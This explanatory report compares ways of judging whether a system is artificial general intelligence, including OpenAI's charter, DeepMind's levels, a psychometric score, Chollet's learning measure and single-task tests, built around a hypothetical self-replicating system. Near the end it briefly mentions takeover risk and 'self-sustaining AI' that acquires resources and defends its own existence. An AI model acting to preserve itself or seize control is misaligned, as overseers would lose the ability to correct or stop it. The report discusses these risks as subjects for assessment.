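# How to judge whether a system is artificial general intelligence: task coverage, self-replication and the test of a good novel

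## What AGI was meant to name, and the system to be judged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, whereas narrow AI does one kind of job, such as playing chess or recognising faces. People disagree about nearly everything else in the definition, including which tasks count, which people set the human level, whether the machine must be able to do physical tasks, and whether it must learn new skills unaided. The leading AI companies have all named AGI as their goal and some government strategies now mention it, so the definition also matters outside research. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warns in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the same policy could apply differently depending on how AGI is defined.

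### The history of the term

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote the paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of molecule-sized machines for manufacturing. He feared an arms race between states whose factories and armies could run without people. He used the term for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take over from people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that now needs a human mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle.

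Gubrud's standard is whether a system can replace people in their work. He wrote that such systems need not be conscious or have any competence beyond what their use requires. He added that a fully automated production system is "by definition potentially self-replicating", although he expected ordinary heavy industry to copy itself much more slowly than molecular machines would.

Few people noticed Gubrud's phrase. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on broadly capable AI, under the working title "Real AI". In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he explained that he knew the title would annoy people, because narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed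 "Artificial General Intelligence". The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing. Goertzel gives two reasons for avoiding that term in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insulting name for a program as good at chess as IBM's Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later, when someone pointed him to it. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the coinage to the mid-20th century. The ambition does go back that far, but the earliest known use of the phrase is from 1997, about fifty years later.

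Goertzel's circle had something different in mind from Gubrud's automated war economy. Mitchell describes their use of the term as a reaction against the narrowing of the field around the time of Deep Blue, when researchers concentrated on single tasks such as games. (Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone who worked on those tasks.) Goertzel's early definition, quoted in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built, but does not mention jobs. So almost from the beginning, the term has meant both a substitute for human labour and a machine that can learn whatever it needs to.

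Early hopes for thinking machines also included physical abilities. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight." Robots then lagged far behind software, an example of Moravec's paradox, which holds that many things that are easy for people, such as folding laundry or turning a doorknob, are hard for machines, and vice versa. According to Mitchell, the common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once this became obvious. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later of whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News describes a further narrowing, to most of the "economically valuable" tasks that a person does at a computer. The phrase "economically valuable" also appears in OpenAI's charter. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president,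 was using the computer-based sense in 2026 when he forecast AI that could do almost "any intellectual task of how you use your computer", as R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports.

Each of these steps shortens the list, which brings AGI nearer without any change in the machines. Some observers think this is happening because companies have turned from research ambitions to products, while others suspect companies of trimming the definition to fit the models they already have. Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about work and left out any skill that the work did not require, so it is a little too simple to say that the definition has slid from "everything" to "paid work". Since then, definitions have dropped the work done in mines and factories.

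### Operational definitions

A dispute like this can go on indefinitely while each side relies on its own sense of the word "intelligence". One way to end it is to use an operational definition, which specifies what to observe or measure to decide whether a term applies. Mineralogists, for example, call one mineral harder than another if the first can scratch the second. Two people who disagree about what hardness really is will still get the same answer when they test the same two stones.

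In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one he called closely related and relatively unambiguous. He declined to answer the original question by defining "machine" and "think". If the meaning of those words lay in how people commonly use them, he reasoned, the answer would have to come from a survey such as a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd.

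Turing replaces "Can machines think?" with a question about a party game. An interrogator sits in a separate room from a man and a woman and tries to work out from their answers which is which. The answers are typed so that voices don't give the players away. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as when the game is played between a man and a woman. The interrogator's wrong decisions can be counted and compared with the number made when both players are human.

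But the new question differs from the old one. Someone can watch a machine fool many interrogators and still deny that it thinks, and more rounds of the game won't change their mind. An operational definition therefore has to pass two checks. Different people who apply it must reach the same verdict, and it must measure what they cared about in the first place. For AGI, the second check is usually harder to pass. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's game with an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can acceptably perform. This is much closer than Turing's game to what worried Gubrud, but the word "acceptably" still requires judgement, because different people will have to decide what counts as acceptable work for a bookkeeper and for a nurse.

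A claim that a system is AGI can't be checked without a definition of AGI. In September 2026, the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI spoke of AGI as having arrived, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

### Generality and performance

Any test of AGI has to distinguish generality, which is how many kinds of task a system can do, from performance, which is how well it does each of them. The word "intelligence" tends to blur the two. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) gives an example of each extreme. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general.

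Task coverage is the share of a stated list of tasks that a system does at or above a stated human standard. In an invented example, an early language model does 60 of 100 listed tasks as well as an unskilled adult, but only 5 as well as a trained worker. A calculator does 3 of the tasks better than anyone alive. The language model therefore covers far more of the list than the calculator by the first standard but only slightly more by the second, though neither system has changed. A claim about coverage is close to meaningless unless it specifies both the list and the human standard.

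People who weigh the two quantities differently disagree about whether the same machine is AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google judges by generality and holds that AGI arrived with the early language models. Many others now use "AGI" for something well above human level, which the field has traditionally called superintelligence. President Trump recently ordered US federal agencies to replace the field's name, "artificial intelligence", with "super intelligence", which is a claim about performance, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*.

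Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first. Neither quantity captures this complaint. Coverage measures what a system can do, not how much text or electricity went into it. That omission might not matter to an employer, but it probably should matter to someone who follows Goertzel in looking for the ability to learn.

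The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that there is any such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural". She argues that cognitive abilities can work against each other; young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. Goertzel agrees with much of this and says that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general. A system can still be judged by counting the tasks it can do, because this does not require a single faculty behind them all. But if no intelligence is totally general, generality comes in degrees, and anyone who calls a system "general" has chosen a cut-off.

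### The test case

A hypothetical system makes the consequences of these choices easier to see. Three things are true of it:

- It does every scorable task.
- It can build more of itself.
- It cannot write a good novel.

This report calls the system to be judged the test case. It is a thought experiment, and nobody has published it as a definition of AGI. The closest proposals, by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, are based on whether machines could keep going without people.

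A task is scorable if people can check its result against a criterion fixed in advance, without appeal to taste. For example, they can check whether a ledger balances, a bridge carries its rated load, a weld passes inspection, or a proof contains an invalid step. Scorable tasks can be physical, so the test case covers much that definitions of AGI limited to computer work leave out.

"More of itself" could mean anything from copying files onto a second computer to rebuilding the chip plants, mines and power stations that the software depends on. A working copy is a checkable result, so a system that did every scorable task would already have this ability, much as Gubrud saw that fully automated industry could reproduce itself. Self-replication is still worth listing separately, because a machine might do every listed job in a chip plant and depend on people for one that nobody had thought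 to write down.

The system in the test case can write a 100,000-word novel in correct English, in which characters' eyes stay the same colour and trains run to the printed timetable, because someone can check each of those things. But the novel is not good. The three statements do not settle how well the system does other things that have no score, such as telling a joke.

Lopsidedness of this kind is plausible. Researchers have tested AI models largely on discrete problems with known answers, as Science News observes, so most of the evidence of progress comes from tasks that can be scored. Goertzel complains that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark. The test case is an extreme version of that complaint, in which the machine can do everything else that anyone can check.

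The system is AGI by Gubrud's wording if all the work that a mine or an army needs from its people can be checked, since neither needs anyone to write a good novel. It is not AGI if the standard is being able to do any task that some human can do.

### Priced tasks and scorable tasks

Saying that the test case does everything "economically evaluable" would be short but ambiguous. The phrase can mean priced tasks, which someone pays for, or tasks scorable in economic terms, whose results people can check as a sum of money or a number of sales. Some tasks are both priced and scorable, some are only one, and some are neither.

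| | Scorable | Not scorable |
|---|---|---|
| **Priced** | Bookkeeping | Writing a good novel |
| **Rarely or never priced** | Solving a chess problem | Consoling a friend |

Both paid and unpaid tasks include some whose results can be checked against criteria set in advance and some whose results can't. Firms pay bookkeepers, whose accounts can be checked against the bank statement. Publishers pay novelists, though editors have no criterion set in advance for whether a manuscript is good. A program can fully verify the solution to a "White mates in three" chess problem, but hardly anyone will pay for one. People console grieving friends for free, and there is no mark scheme for how well they do it.

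Tasks can move between these groups. A task can acquire a price when a market for it appears, as when therapists charge for something close to consolation. Whether a task can be scored depends on how it is worded. jasmi.news asks whether doing your taxes, writing a poem, negotiating a salary and falling in love count as cognitive tasks. Doing taxes belongs with bookkeeping, and writing a poem belongs with writing a novel, though it pays less. A salary negotiation produces a figure, which can be scored, but it also affects whether the two people still want to work together, which is much harder to score. Falling in love, if it is a task at all, belongs with consoling a grieving friend.

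If "economically evaluable" tasks are those with a price, a system that does all of them must write good novels, because people pay for them, and the test case falls short. The test case meets the requirement if the phrase covers only tasks whose results can be scored, since that excludes good novels. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree about whether it does every economically evaluable task, because they read the phrase differently.

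Sales add a complication because anyone can count them. "Write a novel that sells 100,000 copies within a year" is a scorable task, and a priced one, because its criterion is fixed in advance and the person who adds up the receipts doesn't have to use taste, even though the buyers do. Writing a good novel is a different task. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly in Herman Melville's lifetime, and plenty of best-sellers are out of print within a generation. So the test case, which does every scorable task, can produce a best-seller to order, perhaps with the help of a very large advertising campaign, but it still can't write a good novel.

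## Choosing a definition: what each one counts as success

Definitions of AGI differ in what a system has to do and in who decides whether it has done it. Some require the system to do paid work. Others require it to reach a certain rank among humans, score well on a battery of psychological tests, learn quickly, or succeed at a single revealing task. One system can meet some of these definitions and fail the rest, so the verdict usually depends on which definition is chosen.

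### Paid work: OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, quotes this definition alongside Gubrud's from 1997, and both are about machines taking over people's work. "Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that somebody has to steer at every step, and "outperform" means that matching humans is not enough. If "economically valuable" means having a market price, which is the natural reading, writing novels is included, but "most" allows a system to fail at some of this work and still qualify.

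To reach a verdict, someone would have to list the work, compare the system with people at each item, and decide whether the wins add up to "most". The charter contains no such list and no rule for the adding up. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point to the same two gaps. (Theirs is a RAND report that language models largely drafted and people then checked.)

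The second gap can change whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Sixty of them cook, clean and look after people for $20,000 a year each, and forty work in offices for $80,000 each. A system that outperforms every office worker but can't do physical work covers 40% of the workers and 73% of the wages ($3.2 million out of $4.4 million). It counts as AGI only if "most" is measured by wages rather than by number of workers.

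The definition still has strengths. It needs no theory of intelligence, and a company would struggle to satisfy it by training a model on exam questions. It also concerns something people outside the field care about, which is whether a machine could do their job.

But the list of valuable work changes as machines improve. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations by hand. Hardly anyone pays a person to do that work now that machines do it, so a machine gets no credit under the charter for beating human computers. More generally, a task loses most of its economic value once machines can do it cheaply, and the work left to people makes up more of what is valuable. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that an evaluator would have to test the system against an ever-growing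 set of tasks.

The wording also leaves open whether the system must be in use or only capable of doing the work. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when firms adopt it widely, and when it measurably changes the economy. Forecasters often treat these three dates as one. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than electrical wiring, so the gap for AI may be much shorter. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

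OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also used a much blunter economic measure, under which AGI is an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. An accountant could check whether a system meets this definition. But *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the measure has little to do with generality, since the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent.

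### A rank among people: DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaced a single threshold for AGI with a grid. One axis is generality, which is either narrow or general. The other is performance, measured by the percentage of skilled adults the system can match. A system at the 90th percentile, for instance, does a task at least as well as 90 out of 100 people who have the skill. The team worked at Google DeepMind and included Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel.

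| Level | Human standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | An unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Image generators such as DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
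| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None |

Level 0, below these, is for software with no AI in it. The fifth version of *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* renamed level 4 "Exceptional", so both names are in use.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists six principles behind the grid, several of which would affect whether a real system qualifies. A system qualifies by what it can do, so it doesn't have to think like a person or be conscious. It must be capable of the work, but nobody has to have deployed it. Physical tasks don't count, but metacognitive ones do, such as learning a new skill or recognising when to ask for help. The tasks should also resemble things people value in real life, and The Decoder notes that this includes artistic value as well as economic and social value. Writing a good novel could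 therefore be on a DeepMind list of tasks even if nobody would pay for the novel.

The grid allows people to disagree more precisely. Someone who calls an early chatbot AGI because it can talk about anything, and someone who denies it because the chatbot does most things badly, can both accept "level 1, general". The drawback is that the names of levels 1 to 4 on the general side all include "AGI" (level 5 is "artificial superintelligence"). ChatGPT was an "Emerging AGI" in 2023, and a company could call it "AGI" in a press release just by leaving out "Emerging".

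A more serious weakness is that the 2023 framework did not include a fixed set of tasks. It sets percentiles carefully, but a percentile needs a test and a sample of people who have taken it. Two evaluators who choose different tasks can rate the same model at different levels.

In March 2026 a largely new team at the company took up that problem. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

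Their procedure has three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on the answers, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty, and report the ten percentages as a profile.

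A system below the median on even one faculty is likely to struggle with some real-world tasks. One above the median on all ten does at least as well as half the sample on each. Burnell and colleagues don't name a profile that counts as AGI, and they would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

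This human standard differs from the one in the 2023 grid. The median adult with a school diploma would be a poor bookkeeper compared with the median skilled bookkeeper. A headline that a system has "passed the 50th percentile" could therefore refer to either of two quite different achievements, both measured by frameworks from the same company.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to test the model alone or together with its harness, the software that gives the model its tasks, stores its notes and passes on its actions. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, since outsiders often can't separate the parts. They admit that this is odd, rather like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If the system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of its searching. At a minimum, they require that people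 in the comparison sample get the same tools.

Creativity is not among the ten faculties. Creative work is commonly defined as both new and good, but Burnell and colleagues argue that quality is highly subjective and varies by field, especially when a work has entirely novel features. They would instead test processes that contribute to creativity, such as switching between ways of thinking and producing a wide variety of ideas. That is reasonable for people building a test, but a perfect profile would not show that a system can write anything worth reading.

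Many of the tests this framework needs do not exist yet. The team reports large gaps in tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public hackathon on the data-science site Kaggle to help build the missing ones. No one has shown how closely a score on each faculty predicts performance at real work, and the team says this still needs empirical study.

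### Marks out of 100: the psychometric definition

Hendrycks and colleagues took a similar approach five months earlier and did produce a number. They count a system as AGI if it at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. To make this testable, they borrow from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities. For more than a century, psychologists have given people many tests and looked at which scores rise and fall together. That work led to Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human cognition into broad abilities and many narrower ones beneath them.

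The definition uses ten broad abilities and gives each of them 10 points. A system that earns all 100 is AGI. The scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, add up like this:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
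| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Of the 30 points that separate the models, 13 come from mathematics and reasoning and another 10 from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 scored nothing. GPT-5 still lacked 43 points, 22 of them in memory. It scored zero for storage because it could not retain new information between sessions, and it lost points for retrieval because it often made things up.

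GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so the 57% figure does not describe what the best systems can do now.

Each score comes from smaller items, many of them with a pass mark. The science component carries 2 points, and a system gets both by showing proficiency in any two of physics, chemistry and biology, for example by earning the top grade of 5 on the American Advanced Placement exams. For common sense, one requirement is a score above 85% on a published set of questions about everyday physical situations. But a good result on an existing test is often only evidence that a system can do the tasks the definition specifies. Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders to try the system themselves with the best tests available at the time, and they accept that different graders may arrive at different totals.

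Writing is worth 3 points out of 100. The battery tests whether a system can write a sentence, a paragraph and an essay, and a system earns all 3 points if it scores at least 4 out of 6 on the essay questions of the GRE, an admissions exam for American graduate schools. GPT-4 already had full marks in 2023. Adding the 3 points for spelling, grammar and proofreading and the 1 point for writing speed brings the total to only 7, and none of those points depends on literary quality. A novel appears in the memory questions, but the user wrote it and the system only has to recall how the draft ended. A system could therefore score 100% without being able to write a good novel.

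An advantage of this definition over the charter is that anyone can apply it. It also exposes weaknesses that ordinary benchmarks miss. Developers often make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by putting all the relevant documents into its input every time, and for unreliable recall by attaching a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", because they use strength in one area to cover for weakness in another and make a system look more general than it is. Counting the workarounds toward generality is also defensible, since an employer may not care whether an assistant remembers a client or looks the client up.

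The total is the weakest part of the scheme, as its designers acknowledge. A system could score 90% with a zero for memory storage and still be badly impaired, so they recommend publishing the ten scores as well as the sum. The total also depends on the choice to weight the ten scores equally. If storage counted double, GPT-5's 57 points would be out of 110, and its score would drop from 57% to about 52%.

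The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. According to the paper, a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested dimension. Many college graduates would lose points on calculus or musical rhythm. People can score below 100% and still have general intelligence in the ordinary sense, so 100% is an odd threshold for deciding that a machine has it.

### Learning efficiency: Chollet

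The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a given task by supplying enough training data or by building in enough knowledge, and that the result shows how much they spent. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. Three quantities enter into it: priors, which are what the system has at the start; experience, which is the practice it gets; and generalisation difficulty, which is how far the test departs from anything the system practised on. Leaving out the weights he attaches to different tasks and skill levels, the measure is roughly:

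intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game. In invented units, the game's difficulty is 100 and both programs start with priors of 50. The first needs 50 units of practice and scores 100 ÷ (50 + 50), or 1. The second needs 5 million and scores about 0.00002. Any test of task coverage would rate them the same, but Chollet would rate the first about 50,000 times as intelligent.

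This captures Joscha Bach's complaint about machines that have to read the entire internet first, and it fits Goertzel's early emphasis on learning.

Nobody works out the formula for a real system, because Chollet measures difficulty, priors and experience by the length of the shortest computer program that would capture them, and no general method exists for finding that length. It is also unclear whether a language model's training text counts as priors or as experience. Chollet therefore also published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require little knowledge, so having read a lot doesn't help much. A later edition, ARC-AGI-3, figures in the AGI claims of 2026.

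Chollet's definition yields a quantity with no cut-off, so it can be used to rank systems but can't be used to identify which are AGI unless someone adds a threshold. It also conflicts with economic definitions. A machine that had learned every job in the economy very inefficiently would score low, even though it could replace the people who do those jobs.

### Imitation and single-task tests

The oldest proposals use a single task that seems to require everything else. Turing's game is broad because typed conversation can cover any subject, but it rewards resemblance to people, including their weaknesses. Turing realised that the machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine.

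Short Turing tests with untrained judges are also fairly easy to pass. The forecasting site Metaculus has tried to set a harder test in its questions about when AGI will arrive. Its question on the first general AI system requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try to expose the machine and can exchange images and audio as well as text. The same system must assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, answer exam questions across dozens of subjects with high accuracy, and solve programming problems.

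A forecasting site needs conditions like these because someone eventually has to declare that the event has happened. But forecasters are then predicting those particular feats rather than whatever a wider definition would require. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the dates on such sites earlier than those from expert surveys, since a narrower definition is easier to meet.

Other tests put the machine in an unfamiliar place. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested sending it into a random kitchen to make a cup of coffee. Fluent conversation would not be enough, because it would have to find the coffee maker, the mugs and the coffee in a room nobody had described to it. Goertzel proposed a robot college student that would enrol at a university, take the same classes as everyone else and earn a degree. The university, which already examines people, would decide whether it passed,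 although universities design their exams for humans with human memories.

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" in January 2026. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary office software. A judge designs an experience lasting several days, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls with feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the skilled human. Developers can't prepare for a fixed set of questions because the judge chooses the job. But the result depends heavily on the judge and the job, and a test of one job over a few days covers very little of the economy.

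All the single-task tests assume that a system that can do one task can do many others. This works well for people, since someone who can make coffee in a strange kitchen or keep up a conversation for two hours can almost certainly do a great many other things. The inference is much weaker for a machine that engineers may have built to pass the test. Chess was the standard example of this problem before the newer tests appeared: strong human players are usually clever in other ways, but Deep Blue could beat the world champion and do nothing else. Failing a test is still informative, since a machine that can't make coffee in a strange kitchen lacks an ability that most adults have, but passing is much weaker evidence about abilities the test leaves out.

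### Proposals to drop the term

Some researchers conclude from this variety that the field should stop aiming at AGI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) decline to define AGI. They describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

The first trap, the "illusion of consensus", is that people who share a word assume they share an aim. This leads to a second problem, bad science. If a researcher hasn't specified what "AGI" or "understanding" would look like, no experiment can count against the claim that a model has it, and almost any result can be presented afterwards as progress. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied human intelligence for generations without agreeing on what it is, so borrowing their word does not give AI researchers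 a settled object to measure. (That is awkward for the psychometric definition, which relies on one theory among several, however well tested.)

A third trap is to treat the choice of definition as purely technical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare intelligence with health, because both words carry judgements about what is desirable. OpenAI's definition, for example, measures success by economic value, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that this choice has no obvious basis in engineering or the public interest. They call it an example of the "goal lottery", in which incentives or luck decide what researchers pursue. They also suspect that ARC, whatever its merits, has become another leaderboard on which companies compete.

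The remaining traps are "generality debt", which means building a flexible tool and putting off the decision about what it is for, and "normalized exclusion", which concerns the people and disciplines left out when the field sets its goals. They recommend pursuing several specific goals at once, chosen with help from a wider range of people. If the field must have a single aim, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is at least as vague as AGI and would presumably start the same arguments about what counts.

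Goldfeder and colleagues, including the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, object to the word "general" and want a different goal. They argue that humans are not general, because evolution specialised us for the tasks that mattered to our survival, and that we don't notice our blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, who is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it. Any decent chess program beats him easily, and such a program is not especially hard to write.

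Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. In his view, a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides seem to be right about their own question. But a definition of AGI usually requires only the range of things that people can do, and an evaluator can test for that range whether or not "general" is a good name for it.

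The paper judges definitions by whether their goal is feasible, whether they use "general" consistently, and whether anyone can assess progress, and few definitions pass. The psychometric definition fails on consistency because human cognition is not general, and DeepMind's levels fail on feasibility because no system with finite resources could perform so many tasks so well. The wording of OpenAI's charter appears twice in the paper's table of failed definitions. It is labelled "not assessable" where it is credited to OpenAI and "not consistent" where it is mistakenly credited to Morris and colleagues. The paper allows that a definition can fail in more than one way, but the slip suggests that the three labels are easy to assign.

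The paper proposes replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. The measure is how quickly the system learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's idea, except that he takes human intelligence as the reference point. The definition also allows specialists, because the paper argues that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry will probably do each worse than a specialist would.

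The proposal does not define "utility" and leaves others to decide whether it should mean economic value, social agreement or something else. An evaluator would therefore still have to choose which new skills to time, much as an evaluator using OpenAI's charter has to choose which work to count.

Defenders of the term "AGI" can reply that even a loose definition may let people recognize progress toward AGI. Medicine has long managed with a contested idea of health, because doctors can agree that a patient is getting better without agreeing on what perfect health is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues partly agree, since they cite privacy and fairness as contested ideas and say that contested topics are not bad in themselves. Morris and colleagues built this reply into their framework through the principle of focusing on the path to AGI, not a single endpoint.

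Goldfeder and colleagues raise this objection and reject it. They say that words matter a great deal when they name the goal of a whole field, and that the belief that humans are general has already led people to aim at mimicking humans, which is too small an ambition. This is a fair warning to anyone planning research, but it doesn't show that the direction is useless. A broader, more capable machine would count as progress under nearly every definition above.

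The reply works less well when something depends on the exact moment AGI is reached. Researchers can work towards AGI for decades without agreeing on where it begins, but a contract that ends when AGI arrives, or a law that applies from that day, needs a threshold that both sides can identify.

### Matching the definition to the purpose

Sarma and colleagues describe policy exercises from 2024 in which participants responded to imagined AI crises. The participants' recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

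Someone forecasting jobs should probably start with the charter's definition, add a list of work and say what "most" refers to. They also need to say whether the forecast is about what machines can do or what employers have adopted. Survey organisers have proposed variants that count occupations, as has Nils Nilsson with his employment test.

None of the main definitions is a good guide to takeover risk, the danger that AI systems could seize control from people. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system could be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology well before it is general. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish AGI from "cyberwarfare AI" and from "self-sustaining AI", which could run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. Either could arrive before or after AGI. Definitions based on self-replication are more relevant to takeover risk.

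The parties to a contract want one verdict that an outsider can confirm, even if the measure is crude. A psychologist studying minds, by contrast, would learn more from ten separate scores and doesn't need a threshold for AGI.

| Purpose | Most suitable definition | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting jobs | OpenAI's charter, with a stated list of work and a meaning for "most" | Firms may adopt a system long after it becomes capable |
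| Assessing takeover risk | Tests of specific dangerous abilities and of self-replication | A system can pass these without being general |
| Settling a contract | A fixed test or an audited profit figure, with an outside judge | The criterion may have little to do with intelligence |
| Studying minds | The ability profiles of Burnell and colleagues or Hendrycks and colleagues; Chollet's measure for learning | Scores may not predict performance at real work |

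## Listing the tasks and setting the human standard

An evaluator who lists the tasks and picks the human standard makes choices that can move a score by tens of percentage points.

### Sources for the list

Evaluators usually start from an existing list of tasks. One source is O\*NET, a public database maintained by the US Department of Labor that divides more than 900 occupations into tasks. For example, bookkeepers' tasks include checking entries for accuracy, and those of poets, lyricists and creative writers include writing novels. O\*NET also records how important workers think each task is and how often they do it, which evaluators can use to weight the tasks.

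Researchers usually shorten the list to what they can test. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from O\*NET and kept those that involve only text and that a language model could attempt. This left more than 6,000 tasks, and experienced workers judged the models' output. This is a sensible way to study language models, but "most tasks" on such a list means most text-based tasks, and the list excludes physical work such as repairing a roof. The paper's forecasts also concern work of "minimally sufficient quality", a lower standard than the "outperform" in OpenAI's charter.

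DeepMind's levels leave out physical tasks too. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find this puzzling, because physical tasks seem no harder to define and test than mental ones. It is easier to check whether a robot has folded a shirt than whether a chatbot has been tactful. They regard the preference for mental work as a value judgement that influences which machines people build. A company that makes only software has a practical reason to test only computer work, but it can still publish the result without calling it a score for all work.

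### Counting tasks and counting jobs

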